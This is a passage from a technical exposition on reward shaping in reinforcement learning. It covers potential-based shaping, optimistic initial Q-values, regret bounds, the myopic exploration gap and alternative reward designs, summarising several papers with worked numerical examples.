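The unrestricted reward must also be chosen carefully. With the same +1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal returns 6.9, including the task reward, but walking to square 10, stepping left and starting again forever returns 8.8. The agent therefore has the same incentive as the bicycle that rode in circles. If the designer raises the penalty for left to 10, the loop returns only 3.5, and the reward again gives an average of 37.5 steps.

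### How accurate the potential has to be

In this corridor, the agent can get close to the figure of 37.5 steps without using V∗ as the potential. This matters in practice because a designer who knew V∗ would already have solved the task. Suppose the designer knows only that squares further to the right are better, and uses each square's number as its potential. With γ = 0.9, a step right then earns a positive shaping reward from any of the first eight squares and zero from square 9. The agent reaches the goal in 38.6 steps on average, about one more than with the best potential, although the potentials are far from the true values.

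The scale of the potential does not matter for the first success either. Multiplying V∗ by any positive number leaves the average at 51.9, because it does not change the result of any comparison between left and right. The scale does matter later, since with a potential of 2V∗ the step into the goal gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, and the first success therefore lowers the value of the action that produced it.

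An error in a single square can do more harm than an error in the scale. Suppose the potential is right everywhere except in square 5, where the designer sets it to 0. In the equivalent learner without shaping, both actions in square 5 start at 0. If the agent goes left there first, the value of left rises above 0, because square 1 has a positive value. Right is still at 0, so the agent chooses left on every later visit until a random ε-move takes it right. If the designer had set the potential of square 5 too high instead, the agent would have made some extra visits there, but it would have received less than the table's estimates and lowered them.

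Müller and Kudenko examined errors that affect every state in the same way. In their 25 by 25 grid, even a perfect potential failed when the starting values were too far from zero. Their remedy leaves the starting table alone and shifts the potential of every state except the final ones by a constant:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where Q₀ is the common starting value and r is the reward for an ordinary step. The shift adds b to the reward of every step that does not end the episode. When r is 0, it equals −Q₀, so it simply cancels the starting table. With Q₀ = 1 and γ = 0.95, for example, b is 0.05 and the potential falls by 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the learner then behaves like one without shaping whose table starts at Φ.

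They tested the formula on a grid world with starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and a potential based on distance to the goal. When the agent was rewarded only at the goal, it found the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only if the constant b matched the starting value. Other values of b brought no improvement in that time. The same knowledge of the task, with states ranked in the same order, therefore led to fast learning or none depending on b.

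The shift has a side effect when every step gives a reward of −1. The formula then gives b = 1 for a starting value of 0, and the potential falls by 1/0.05 = 20. Final states keep a potential of zero, so the shift gives the agent an extra 20 for ending an episode anywhere, even when the program cuts the episode off after 250 steps. Some agents kept going back to the square where an earlier episode had been cut off, so the runs either converged very quickly or did not converge at all. Each result is an average over only five training runs. By the theorem, potential-based shaping still preserves the optimal policy here, but the agents did not have enough steps to find it.

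The shape of the potential also matters. With a positive potential, a step towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward if it raises the potential by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. On a 25 by 25 grid the goal is 48 steps away, so a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gains about 0.021 per step. With γ = 0.95, steps towards the goal earn a negative shaping reward once this potential exceeds 0.4. Müller and Kudenko therefore used a potential that grows exponentially, with a base of 32. With γ = 0.95, a step then earns a positive shaping reward if it raises the exponent by more than about 0.015, whatever the current potential. An exponent that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gains 0.021 per step, so every step towards the goal earns a positive shaping reward.

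They also tried the shift with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of the table. A designer cannot easily choose a network's starting values. Untrained networks in these experiments mostly gave values between −1 and 1, and the values of unvisited states can change at any time during training. They tested the shift on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step, and Mountain Car, where it loses 1 for each step until an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a recommended b close to −1 for Cart Pole and close to 1 for Mountain Car.

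In Cart Pole, the potential increased as the pole became more upright. Agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than agents without shaping and reached a better policy, and the exact value of b mattered little within that range. Agents with b above 0 scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, the potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down to change direction. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 reliably solved the task, and b = 1 gave the best policies. Results were averaged over ten training runs per setting, and the runs with good values of b differed little from one another. The results support the sign and rough size of b given by the formula in two small tasks, but the experiments did not include a comparison with rewards outside the potential-based form.

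### Optimistic starting values

The errors in square 5 suggest that a designer who is unsure of the potential should guess too high rather than too low. The polynomial bounds of Koenig and Simmons depend on the same idea, called optimism. If no entry in the table is below the true optimal value, a greedy agent cannot permanently overlook the best action. It either finds that action or keeps trying others until their values fall below that action's value.

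When actions have random effects, a run of bad luck can push the value of a good action too low, and a greedy agent may then never try it again. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, extended the argument to this case. They proved that if a Q-table starts at or above the optimal values and the step size α stays constant and small enough, then after each update every entry is at least Q∗ − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here ε is an allowed error, not the exploration rate.) "Small enough" means

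α ≤ 2ε²(1 − γ)² / (V² ln(2/δ)),

where V is the largest possible return. The condition is severe. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it requires a step size below 0.0000004. In their experiments they used 0.05, so the theorem explains why optimism can work but does not cover the agents they actually trained.

One of their tasks is a noisy version of the corridor. The correct action moves the agent forward only with some probability. If it fails, or if the agent takes any other action, the agent returns to the start. Agents whose tables began at zero did no better than acting at random. Agents with low but nonzero random starting values learned faster than optimistic ones, which needed many updates to bring their high values down.

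A second task reversed that order. The agent started in a corridor between an end worth 10 that was hard to reach and an end worth 1 that was easy to reach. Agents with low starting values quickly settled on the easy end and almost never left it, even though they took a random action in 10% of their steps. They did worse than purely random exploration. Optimistic agents found the better end, and their lead over the others grew exponentially with the length of the corridor.

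Learning from low starting values is fast when nothing misleads the agent, but it can go very badly when something does. Both experiments used starting values that included no knowledge of the task. A designer with a good potential can set it slightly below the true values, as in the corridor, but one who may have misjudged some states has reason to raise it and accept a slower start.

### Potentials that are right to within a factor

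Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied how much an imperfect estimate of V∗ can reduce the experience a learner needs. They measured learning by regret, the return the agent would have collected by acting optimally from the first episode minus the return it did collect. Their estimate Ṽ must satisfy V∗(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state, for some factor β ≥ 1. The closer β can be to 1, the better the estimate. They also assumed that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that each episode lasts H steps, and that each state can be reached at only one step of an episode.

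Their learner modifies an existing algorithm, UCBVI. UCBVI counts how often each action has led to each next state and uses the counts to build a model of the task. It then adds a bonus to the reward of every action, larger for actions it has tried less often, and plans with the model and the bonuses. This makes it optimistic about whatever it does not know yet. Gupta and colleagues used Ṽ to change it in two ways:

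- They scaled the bonuses by Ṽ, so that the bonuses are smaller and shrink sooner where the estimate shows that little is at stake.
- They capped the planned value of each state at βṼ(s), so that the agent cannot remain hopeful about a state that the estimate rules out.

The cap lets the agent ignore parts of the task. Suppose β is 1.5 and an action earns no immediate reward but leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.25. The action is then worth at most 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. If the best action in the current state is worth 1, this one falls short by at least 0.625, and the agent soon stops choosing it. The agent also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. With β = 5, the cap would be 1.25, which is too high to rule out the action.

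The main theorem turns this into a bound. Call Δ the gap by which an action has to fall short, and let P be the set of states that the agent can reach only through actions with at least that gap. Write |S∖P| for the number of remaining states, |A| for the number of actions, T for the number of episodes, and Ṽmax for the largest value of Ṽ. With high probability, the regret is at most of the order of

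H β Ṽmax √( |S∖P| · |A| · T · log terms )

plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of T. The second term becomes large when Δ is small, because it takes many visits to tell two nearly equal actions apart. It also grows with the number of actions on the border of P, which the agent has to try before it can ignore what lies behind them. The bound holds for whichever Δ makes the sum smallest.

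For comparison, the standard bound contains H² in place of HβṼmax and counts all the states instead of only the remaining ones. In a task with a total reward of at most 1 per episode, with H = 100, β = 1.5 and Ṽmax = 1, replacing H² with HβṼmax reduces the leading term by a factor of 67. Counting only the remaining states reduces it much less. If the estimate rules out half of a maze, the leading term falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%, which halves the number of episodes needed to reach the same average regret per episode. These figures compare upper bounds, which may not reflect how fast the agents actually learn.

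Gupta and colleagues therefore also ran simulations in small mazes, with estimates made by multiplying V∗ in each state by a random factor. Their learner had lower regret than plain UCBVI in all of the mazes, and most of the gain typically came from the cap rather than the smaller bonuses. The learner gained much more in a double corridor, where it could discard the half of the maze that leads away from the goal, than in a single corridor, where every path leads the same way. Factors of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, while much larger ones slowed learning. In open grids the agent still learned well with poor estimates, but where only a few paths led to the goal, errors along those paths slowed its learning a lot.

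This method uses the estimate in bonuses and a hard cap, and the learner explores by counting visits instead of following the ε-greedy rule, so it is not pure potential-based shaping. When βṼ(s) is lower than V∗(s) in some state, the cap prevents the agent from ever learning that state's true value, so it may settle on a suboptimal policy. A potential with the same error might slow learning, but it could not change which policy is optimal. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the learner choose β from a list of candidates during training. In their simulations, this worked about as well as knowing β, except when β was large.

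A pure potential can provide some of this benefit. With Φ = βṼ, a table of zeros, a step size of 1 and deterministic actions, the equivalent learner without shaping starts with every entry at or above the optimal value. When it first tries a poor action and arrives in a new state s′, it replaces the entry with the reward plus the discounted βṼ(s′). If the result is below V∗(s), a greedy agent will not choose that action again, even without a bonus, because the entry for the best action never falls below V∗(s). The regret bound does not cover this learner. If actions had random effects, a single try would not be enough, and the visit counts in UCBVI handle that case.

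### Predicted Q-values and shorter horizons

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, gave the learner predictions of the optimal Q-values instead of state values. Their algorithm also keeps visit counts and upper and lower estimates for each action, so it does more than set a starting table and is not potential-based shaping with a function of the state. Even without these additions, predicted Q-values can rank the actions before the agent has tried any, as look-ahead advice does.

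A third approach uses an estimate of the state values to shorten the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent has to look. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) takes this approach. Gupta and colleagues describe it as closely related to their own work, but attribute its gains to the shorter horizon and their own to a smaller set of states to search. Shortening the horizon changes the problem the agent solves, so this approach is not pure potential-based shaping either.

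In the corridor, if the shaping reward uses Φ = V∗ and γ = 0.9, the learner can use its own smaller discount factor d. Even with d = 0 it learns the right policy, because the best action in each square earns 0 and the other earns less. The agent can judge each action by its immediate reward, without waiting for values to spread back from the goal.

An imperfect potential makes the choice of d important. Suppose an agent can go right to state B, from which the next step ends the episode with a reward of 0.8, or left to state C, from which the next step ends it with a reward of 0.2. The designer wrongly gives B a potential of 0.5 and C a potential of 0.6. Apart from the potential of the first state, which is the same for both routes, the learner's returns are

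0.45 + 0.3d for right and 0.54 − 0.4d for left.

With d = 0.9, the same as in the shaping reward, the returns are 0.72 for right and 0.18 for left, and the learner goes right despite the mistaken potentials. With d = 0 it goes left, and more training does not help, because left is the better action in the problem it is solving. The two returns are equal at d ≈ 0.13. Any larger d gives the correct action here, but the threshold depends on how wrong the potentials are, which the designer generally doesn't know.

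## What rewards outside the potential-based form can do for exploration

In the corridor, a potential helped by changing the agent's initial values. Agents also learn from the random steps they take while exploring, and here the potential-based form has a limitation. A potential shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. The designer only needs the best policy to stay at the top. A reward outside the potential-based form can keep it there while reordering the others, so that a partly correct policy scores higher than a useless one.

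Suppose the only reward in a task is 1 at a distant goal. A policy that misses the goal has a return of 0, whether it stops one step short or walks away at once. Potential-based shaping leaves these policies tied, so an agent that compares policies by their returns gets no guidance until it finds the whole route.

### The myopic exploration gap

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Before each episode, their learner re-estimates its Q-values from all its past data, then explores myopically, for example with the ε-greedy rule. Each episode lasts H steps, and its rewards are nonnegative and sum to at most 1.

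If a learner's current Q-values favour a suboptimal policy, the learner can abandon that policy by discovering any better one. A slightly better policy that differs in one or two actions may be much easier to discover than the optimal policy, which may differ in every action.

The myopic exploration gap measures this trade-off. For an alternative policy, let D be its return minus the return of the current greedy policy. Let c be the smallest number, at least 1, for which the following holds: at every step of the episode, neither of these two policies is more than c times as likely as the exploring agent to be in any given state and take any given action. The gap is then

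α = the largest value of D/√c over all alternative policies.

This version applies when Q-values are stored in a table. For other representations, Dann and colleagues compare the errors in the learner's value estimates under the different policies instead of how often those policies visit each state.

The number of episodes the learner needs scales with 1/α², which equals c/D² for the best alternative. Roughly, the agent needs c episodes to try the alternative once by accident, and it needs more samples to detect a smaller improvement D. By the main theorem, the learner uses one of a given set of suboptimal policies in at most on the order of H²d/α² episodes, times logarithmic terms. Here α is the smallest gap in the set and d measures the size of the problem (for tables, at most the number of states times the number of actions). Dann and colleagues also constructed tasks with S states in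 which the learner needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes, so no analysis can improve the dependence on α in general.

Potential-based shaping leaves the gap unchanged in tabular tasks, so it cannot enlarge a tiny one. This is because shaping does not change D, the difference between two returns, and c depends only on how often the policies visit each state and action.

Some tasks have a large gap without any shaping. If actions do not affect which state comes next, all policies visit the same states. The gap for an ε-greedy agent with A actions is then at least √(ε/A) times the return that the current policy loses. Exploration is easy in such tasks, so restricting the form of the reward can slow learning only slightly.

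### Breadcrumbs on a grid

Dann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a grid in which an agent must walk from a start to a goal. The episode is just long enough for the shortest route, with H = 13. If the agent receives a reward only at the goal, many suboptimal policies have a gap of

α = ½ (ε/A)^(H/2).

The greedy policy may be wrong at every step, in which case the agent takes each correct action only through random exploration, with probability ε/A, and must do so 13 times in a row.

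Now the designer adds a breadcrumb every B steps along the shortest path, and the agent receives 1/(2H) the first time it reaches each one. Any suboptimal policy misses either a breadcrumb or the goal, and it can reach what it missed by changing at most B actions. The gap is therefore at least

α ≥ (1/2H) (ε/A)^(B/2).

For example, let A = 4, ε = 0.2 and B = 2, so ε/A = 0.05. Without breadcrumbs, 1/α² is 4 × 20¹³, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁷. With them, it is at most 26² × 20², or about 2.7 × 10⁵. The breadcrumbs make each improvement 13 times smaller, which multiplies 1/α² by 169, but they also reduce the number of correct actions the agent must take by accident from 13 to 2, which divides it by about 2 × 10¹⁴. These numbers are factors in a bound and do not predict how many episodes an agent would take.

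The regret bounds differ in the same way. With a well-chosen ε, regret after T episodes grows at most like T^(2/3) with breadcrumbs every two steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The general bound for H = 13 grows like T^(14/15). Halving the bound on average regret per episode takes 8 times as many episodes in the first case and 32,768 times as many in the second.

The breadcrumbs are not potential-based because the agent keeps the reward if it later leaves the path. With a potential-based reward, the agent would lose it again. A policy that collects three breadcrumbs and then gets lost scores 3/26, while one that is lost from the start scores 0.

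Dann and colleagues also placed breadcrumbs on a trail to the wrong corner. The optimal policy is still to walk to the goal, so this reward is also policy-preserving. But the agent learns to follow the trail and gets stuck at its end. For policies that collect all the misleading breadcrumbs, the gap is again ½(ε/A)^(H/2), as small as with no breadcrumbs. A reward can therefore preserve the optimal policy and still rank the other policies in a way that misleads the agent. To place the breadcrumbs well, the designer has to know roughly where the path goes.

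### When the starting values decide

The result seems to contradict the ten-square corridor example, where a potential greatly shortened the search for the goal. Dann and colleagues attribute the practical success of potential-based shaping to the starting values, and their appendix gives an example in which those values determine the outcome.

The agent starts at the root of a binary tree with H levels, chooses one of two branches at each level, and has to reach one particular leaf. There is no discounting. They compare three rewards:

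- a reward of 1 at the correct leaf;
- a reward of 1/H for each correct action along the way;
- the reward at the leaf plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 in every state on the correct path after the root and 0 elsewhere.

With the potential, the agent receives 1 for a correct first action and −1 if it leaves the path later. All other rewards are 0, including the one at the correct leaf, where the shaping cancels the original reward of 1.

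Let H = 21 and ε = 0.2. The agent makes 20 choices, so the tree has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves. The table gives 1/α² for a policy that is wrong at every state on the path, and the average number of episodes the agent needs to find the correct path. For the reward of 1/H, the 1/α² value applies to any suboptimal policy. The episode counts assume that the agent breaks ties at random and re-estimates all its values after each episode.

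| Reward | 1/α² | Episodes, Q-values start at 0 | Episodes, Q-values start at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct leaf only | 10²⁰ | 1,048,576 | over 500,000 |
| 1/H per correct action | 4,410 | at most 130 | at most 650 |
| Correct leaf plus potential | 10²⁰ | at most 130 | over 500,000 |

The reward for each correct action works from either starting table. Once the agent prefers the correct actions down to some level, it finds the next one by a single deviation, and the reward makes it prefer that action from then on. When the table starts at −1, the deviation happens on one visit in ten. The figure of 650 allows for episodes in which the agent accidentally leaves the path before reaching that level.

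The potential works only when the agent's value table starts at zero. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a shaped agent that starts at 0 behaves like an unshaped agent whose values start at 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere. A wrong turn lowers a value of 1 to 0, so the agent doesn't take it again. If the shaped agent starts at −1, the equivalent unshaped agent's values start at 0 on the path. A wrong turn also returns 0, so the agent learns nothing from it and still has to guess 19 choices in a row. Dann and colleagues describe the same initial zeros as pessimistic for the original reward and optimistic for the shaped one.

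The designer can fix this within the potential form. Raising the potential on the path from 1 to 2 makes the agent that starts at −1 behave again like an unshaped agent with values of 1 on the path. Müller and Kudenko's shift makes this kind of correction. In the tree, the restriction to potentials slows learning only slightly if the designer knows the learner's starting values, but a great deal if the designer misjudges them.

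Dann and colleagues left starting values out of their analysis to separate the effect of random exploration from that of optimism. Their learner can assign any value to an action it has not tried. The theorem therefore shows only that potentials do not make random deviations more informative, while other rewards can. Any gain from a potential has to come from the starting values.

### Rewards for a known task

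A designer who knows the task can search for rewards that keep its optimal policy but are not potential-based. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start from a target policy and call a reward correct if its optimal policy is the target policy, regardless of how it ranks the others.

Their method aims for a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and a low subjective discount, which is the smallest discount factor from which the target policy stays optimal up to the true γ. A low subjective discount means the agent can choose correctly without looking far ahead. A linear program sets a reward between −1 and 1 for each kind of state, so that the target action exceeds every other action in value by as much as possible at both the true and the subjective discount. The designer needs the transition probabilities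 and the target policy to set up the program.

The first test used random rewards on a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square. Of about 10 million random rewards, only 5,000 were correct. Q-learning learned at very different speeds under these, and a low subjective discount was a reliable sign of fast learning. The linear program then produced a reward under which the agent preferred the target action in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, about 6% more than the 83,666 under the textbook's reward, which already worked.

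The differences were larger in a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent walks from one end to the other. A reward of 1 at the goal gave an action gap of 0.0024. A penalty of 1 per step gave 0.0485, and the linear program's solution, which combined the two, gave 0.0509. The agents with a penalty learned much faster than the one with only a goal reward.

Sowerby and colleagues did not compare these rewards with potential-based shaping, but the penalty is potential-based apart from its scale. A route of n steps has a return of 0.95ⁿ with the goal reward and −20 + 20 × 0.95ⁿ with the penalty. The penalty therefore multiplies every return by 20 and subtracts 20, which makes the action gap 20 times larger but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A designer can get the same effect by multiplying the task reward by 20 and adding a constant potential.

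Subgoal rewards go beyond the potential-based form. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain and rewarded the agent for entering it from either side. A difference of potentials can't reward entry from both sides in the chain unless the reward is the same for every state.

Rewards outside the potential-based form can speed up or slow down learning. When all 19 subgoals had the same reward of −0.7 and other states had −1, the agent learned more slowly than without subgoals. When a linear program chose subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal, the agent learned significantly faster. The subjective discount was 0.9510 for the equal rewards and 0.8232 for the rising ones. It fell to 0.2128 when the linear program chose a separate reward for every state, but another reward function with a separate value for every state, and an action gap near zero, did much worse.

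The knowledge used in the linear program is also enough to compute V∗. With V∗ as the potential, the agent can pick the best action from the immediate reward alone, as in the corridor, so the subjective discount is 0. However, no potential can change the action gap. Experiments are needed to determine whether a larger action gap makes up for a longer horizon.

### Fewer rewarded states

Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) compared rewards of both kinds in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method, ExpRD, also starts from full knowledge of the task and its optimal policies. It requires every policy that is optimal under the new reward to be optimal under the original one. In each state, an optimal action must also beat the non-optimal actions by at least the smallest margin it had over them under the original reward. This condition is weaker than the guarantee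 for potentials, because the new reward may rank the other policies differently and some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal.

Within this constraint, ExpRD maximises a score for informativeness, which measures how clearly the reward separates good actions from bad ones at horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Potential-based shaping with V∗ already reaches the highest possible score, 0, so by this measure a designer who knows V∗ gains nothing by leaving the potential form. Devidze and colleagues leave it because a potential usually gives a nonzero reward in almost every state, which makes the reward hard for a person to read. ExpRD lets the designer limit the number of rewarded states.

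The method was tested on a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, where one move in ten is random and the agent earns a reward of 10 at the goal. Devidze's thesis gives the number of episodes that Q-learning needed to reach 75% and 95% of the best return, averaged over 40 runs. It also gives the smallest margin by which an optimal action beats a non-optimal one under each reward, which is in effect the action gap.

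| Reward | States with a reward | Smallest margin | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.0009 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Potential V∗ | 49 | 0.0009 | 5 | 15 |
| ExpRD, all states | 49 | 1.5147 | 48 | 90 |
| ExpRD, 5 states and the goal | 6 | 0.0009 | 280 | 822 |
| Hand-written, 5 states and the goal | 6 | −0.1645 | never | never |
| Potential from the hand-written reward | 49 | 0.0009 | 79 | 146 |

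Learning was fastest with the potential V∗. ExpRD with all states took six times as many episodes to reach 95%, even though it had the same informativeness score and an action gap about 1,700 times larger. The starting values may explain this, because under the potential V∗, a table that starts near zero already has nearly correct values for the optimal actions.

The hand-written reward gave 1 for the optimal action and −1 for any other action in five important states, including the doorways between rooms. It misled the agent, which never reached 75% of the best return. But when Devidze and colleagues solved the task under this faulty reward and used the resulting state values as a potential, the agent reached 95% in 146 episodes. Computing this potential didn't require solving the original task, although the rewards in the five states relied on knowing the optimal actions there. ExpRD with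 five states took 822 episodes, even though it used full knowledge of the task.

The comparison covers one small room layout and one kind of learner. In a second task, the agent moves along a line, picks up a key and then goes to the goal. The agent could not learn this task from the original reward, but the potential and both versions of ExpRD greatly sped up learning. In both tasks, giving up the potential form made the reward simpler but did not make learning faster than it was with the potential.

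### Ranking states instead of knowing the dynamics

Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, object that these two design methods need knowledge that is often unavailable. They ask the designer only to sort the states into tiers, from worst to best. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), the rewards must satisfy

obstacle reward < ordinary reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

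The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary states forever. The condition makes the goal more attractive than wandering and an obstacle less attractive. For example, with γ = 0.9, suppose lava has a reward of −1, ordinary states −0.9 and the goal 0. These rewards have the right order, but wandering forever returns −9, so stepping into lava is not clearly worse. Zhou and colleagues class a policy as dominated if another policy is at least as good at both reaching the goal early and avoiding lava, and better at one of them. In the textbook grid with lava, 90.5% of 1,000 random rewards with the right order led to dominated policies.

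A reward that meets the condition never leads to a dominated policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. This guarantee is weaker than preserving the optimal policy, so it is consistent with the theorem that only potentials do that in every task. Several policies may be undominated, and they can trade speed against risk differently. The tiered reward leads to one of them, which may not be optimal under a given task reward.

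More tiers can guide the agent through subgoals, but each tier needs a penalty more than 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the one above it. With γ = 0.9 and six tiers, the rewards could be 0, −1, −11, −111, −1,111 and −11,111. Zhou and colleagues report faster learning with tiered rewards than with a per-step penalty or with potential-based shaping that uses subgoals.

### Preserving only where the agent ends up

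Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, relax the guarantee further and report the largest advantage over potentials. Their rewards may change the optimal policy, as long as the agent still ends up in the same place. They define the optimal final volume as the smallest set of states in which an optimally controlled system is certain to stay after some finite time. A shaping reward is acceptable if its final volume lies inside the original one. A robot may then take a slower route to the goal, provided it gets there and stays.

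Suppose the original reward is 1 at every step in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The new reward keeps the 1 in the goal region and may pay anything up to Δ elsewhere, with Δ below 1. An agent that stays outside collects at most Δ/(1 − γ). An agent that goes straight to the goal region, which it can reach within t₀ steps, collects at least γ^(t₀ − 1)/(1 − γ). The guarantee therefore holds if

γ^(t₀ − 1) > Δ.

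They illustrate the advantage with an agent that has to move to a flag and then grab it. The discount factor is 0.7, and the designer gives the flag's position a potential of 0.5. A policy that moves to the flag but never grabs it earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on arrival and −0.15 for every further step it stays there. Its discounted total is 0.35 − 0.7 × 0.15/0.3 = 0, the same as for a policy that never moves towards the flag. If the agent instead receives 0.5 for each step at the flag, the discounted total from arrival onwards is 0.5/0.3, about 1.67, and moving towards the flag looks better.

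This example assumes a learner that evaluates the policy it currently follows. A Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero also considers the untried action of grabbing. It would value that action at 0 and the move to the flag at 0.35, so the potential would guide it. As in the binary tree, the potential guides the agent through the values of actions it has not yet tried.

The main experiments used a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table to a target. The robot's movements were random in 10% of the time steps. Schubert and colleagues based the shaping rewards on a rough plan, a sequence of states they had made by hand for a noise-free version of the task. The robot could not follow this plan directly. Their relaxed reward increased with the system's closeness to the plan and its progress along it, with a maximum of 0.5 outside the goal region. For potential-based shaping, they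 multiplied the same function by 50 and used the result as the potential.

They trained 40 agents for each method with DDPG, an algorithm that uses neural networks for both the policy and the value estimates. An agent counted as consistently successful if the box ended within 0.1 of the target on average over 30 test episodes. With the relaxed reward, some agents reached this standard after about 300 training episodes. No agent trained with the potential or without shaping had reached it after 1,500 episodes.

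Other tasks gave similar results. In an easier pushing task, only one of the 40 agents trained with the potential-based reward succeeded within 1,000 episodes, while most agents trained with the relaxed reward succeeded after about 300. In two tasks where the robot had to pick up a disk and place it, no agent trained with the potential-based reward succeeded. With PPO, a different learning algorithm, the relaxed reward was only slightly better on a simple pushing task but much better on a harder one.

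The guarantee only partly covers these experiments. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5, the inequality holds only if the robot can reach the goal region within seven steps, and it will usually need more because the table is 3 units wide and the robot moves at most 0.1 per step. Schubert and colleagues prove a better bound for rewards that the agent can climb in stages. If the agent can reach a higher stage at every step, any discount factor above 0 is enough. Their smooth reward does not strictly meet the conditions of that proof, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

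Schubert and colleagues may also have chosen a weak potential for the comparison. They tried several, including one based only on the distance to the target, and picked one that did well on the harder of two test tasks. But along the plan, this potential grows in proportion to the waypoint's number. With γ = 0.9, a step from the ninth waypoint to the tenth gets a shaping reward proportional to 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and a step from the twentieth to the twenty-first gets one proportional to 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1. An agent that advances one waypoint at a time is therefore penalised for most of its progress on a long plan. Schubert and colleagues did not test the constant shift or the exponential shape that Müller and Kudenko later used, so part of the advantage they measured may come from their choice of potential.

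## Potential-based shaping with policy gradients, neural networks and changing potentials

Schubert and colleagues trained their robots with neural networks, using algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Wiewiora's theorem concerns a learner with a Q-table and a fixed potential, so it does not cover neural networks or these algorithms. Parts of the theorem carry over, but in a different form for each kind of learner.

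### The average policy gradient does not change

A policy-gradient method does not need a table of Q-values. It stores a policy with adjustable weights w, which gives each action a in state s a probability π(s, a). After an episode, it moves the weights by a small multiple of

ψ(s₀, a₀) G₀ + ψ(s₁, a₁) G₁ + ψ(s₂, a₂) G₂ + …

Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards. The factor ψ(s, a) is the derivative of ln π(s, a) with respect to w, and moving w in that direction makes action a more likely in state s. Actions that precede high returns therefore become more likely.

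Potential-based shaping changes the return from step t to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), by the same cancelling as before, if final states have a potential of zero. The extra term in the update is −ψ(sₜ, aₜ)Φ(sₜ). Its average over the policy's own choices in a state is zero, because the action probabilities always add up to one:

Σ π(s, a) ψ(s, a) = Σ dπ(s, a)/dw = d(1)/dw = 0.

The first half of Property 1 in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) is that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged. The potential acts as a baseline, a number that depends only on the state and that the learner subtracts from the return.

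If a policy in the ten-square corridor starts by choosing left and right with equal probability, and its weights change only when an episode ends at the goal, the first episode takes 2,046 steps on average whatever the potential. The tabular Q-learner needed only 51.9 steps with Φ = V∗ because it updated its values after every step and used them immediately.

An unrestricted reward can change the expected update, and Gupta, Chandak and colleagues give a case where this would help. The exact gradient of the discounted return multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ. Most programs omit that factor, which biases their updates, and no potential can correct the bias. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues prove that some unrestricted reward can correct it if the learner uses a discount factor of 0. This reward is the action's Q-value under the current policy, multiplied by the ratio of discounted to undiscounted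 visits to that state and action. Computing it requires the current policy's Q-values, so the proof shows that such a reward exists but not how much experience it takes to find it.

### The variance can rise or fall

A learner estimates the expected update from a limited number of episodes, so the variance of its estimates affects how fast it learns. According to the second half of Property 1, shaping can increase this variance.

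For example, a policy with a single weight might choose left and right with probability ½ each, so that ψ is ½ for right and −½ for left. Because the policy still makes mistakes later in the episode, its return is 0.4 after right and 0.2 after left. An optimal policy would get a return of 1 from the same state.

| Potential of the state | Update after right | Update after left | Average | Variance |
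|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 (the policy's own value) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 (the optimal value V∗) | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1225 |

The average update always makes right, the better action, more likely. With the policy's own value as the potential, every update equals the average. With V∗, an episode in which the agent goes right makes right less likely, and only averaging over many episodes corrects this. Averaging 9 updates without shaping, or 49 with V∗, reduces the noise to the size of the average update.

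For episodes of one step, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues show that a positive potential raises the variance if it is more than twice the reward of every action. They say V∗ is likely to do this early in training, when the policy is still mediocre. The potential that made tabular Q-learning so fast in the corridor can therefore slow down a policy-gradient learner. In the example, the best potential is the value of the current policy, which changes as the policy improves. Many policy-gradient programs already estimate that value and subtract it as a baseline, so a potential that did only this would add little.

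### A critic that learns what the potential leaves out

The estimate usually comes from a critic, a second function that the program trains to predict the value V(s) of the current policy. PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, works this way. After each step, the program computes the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

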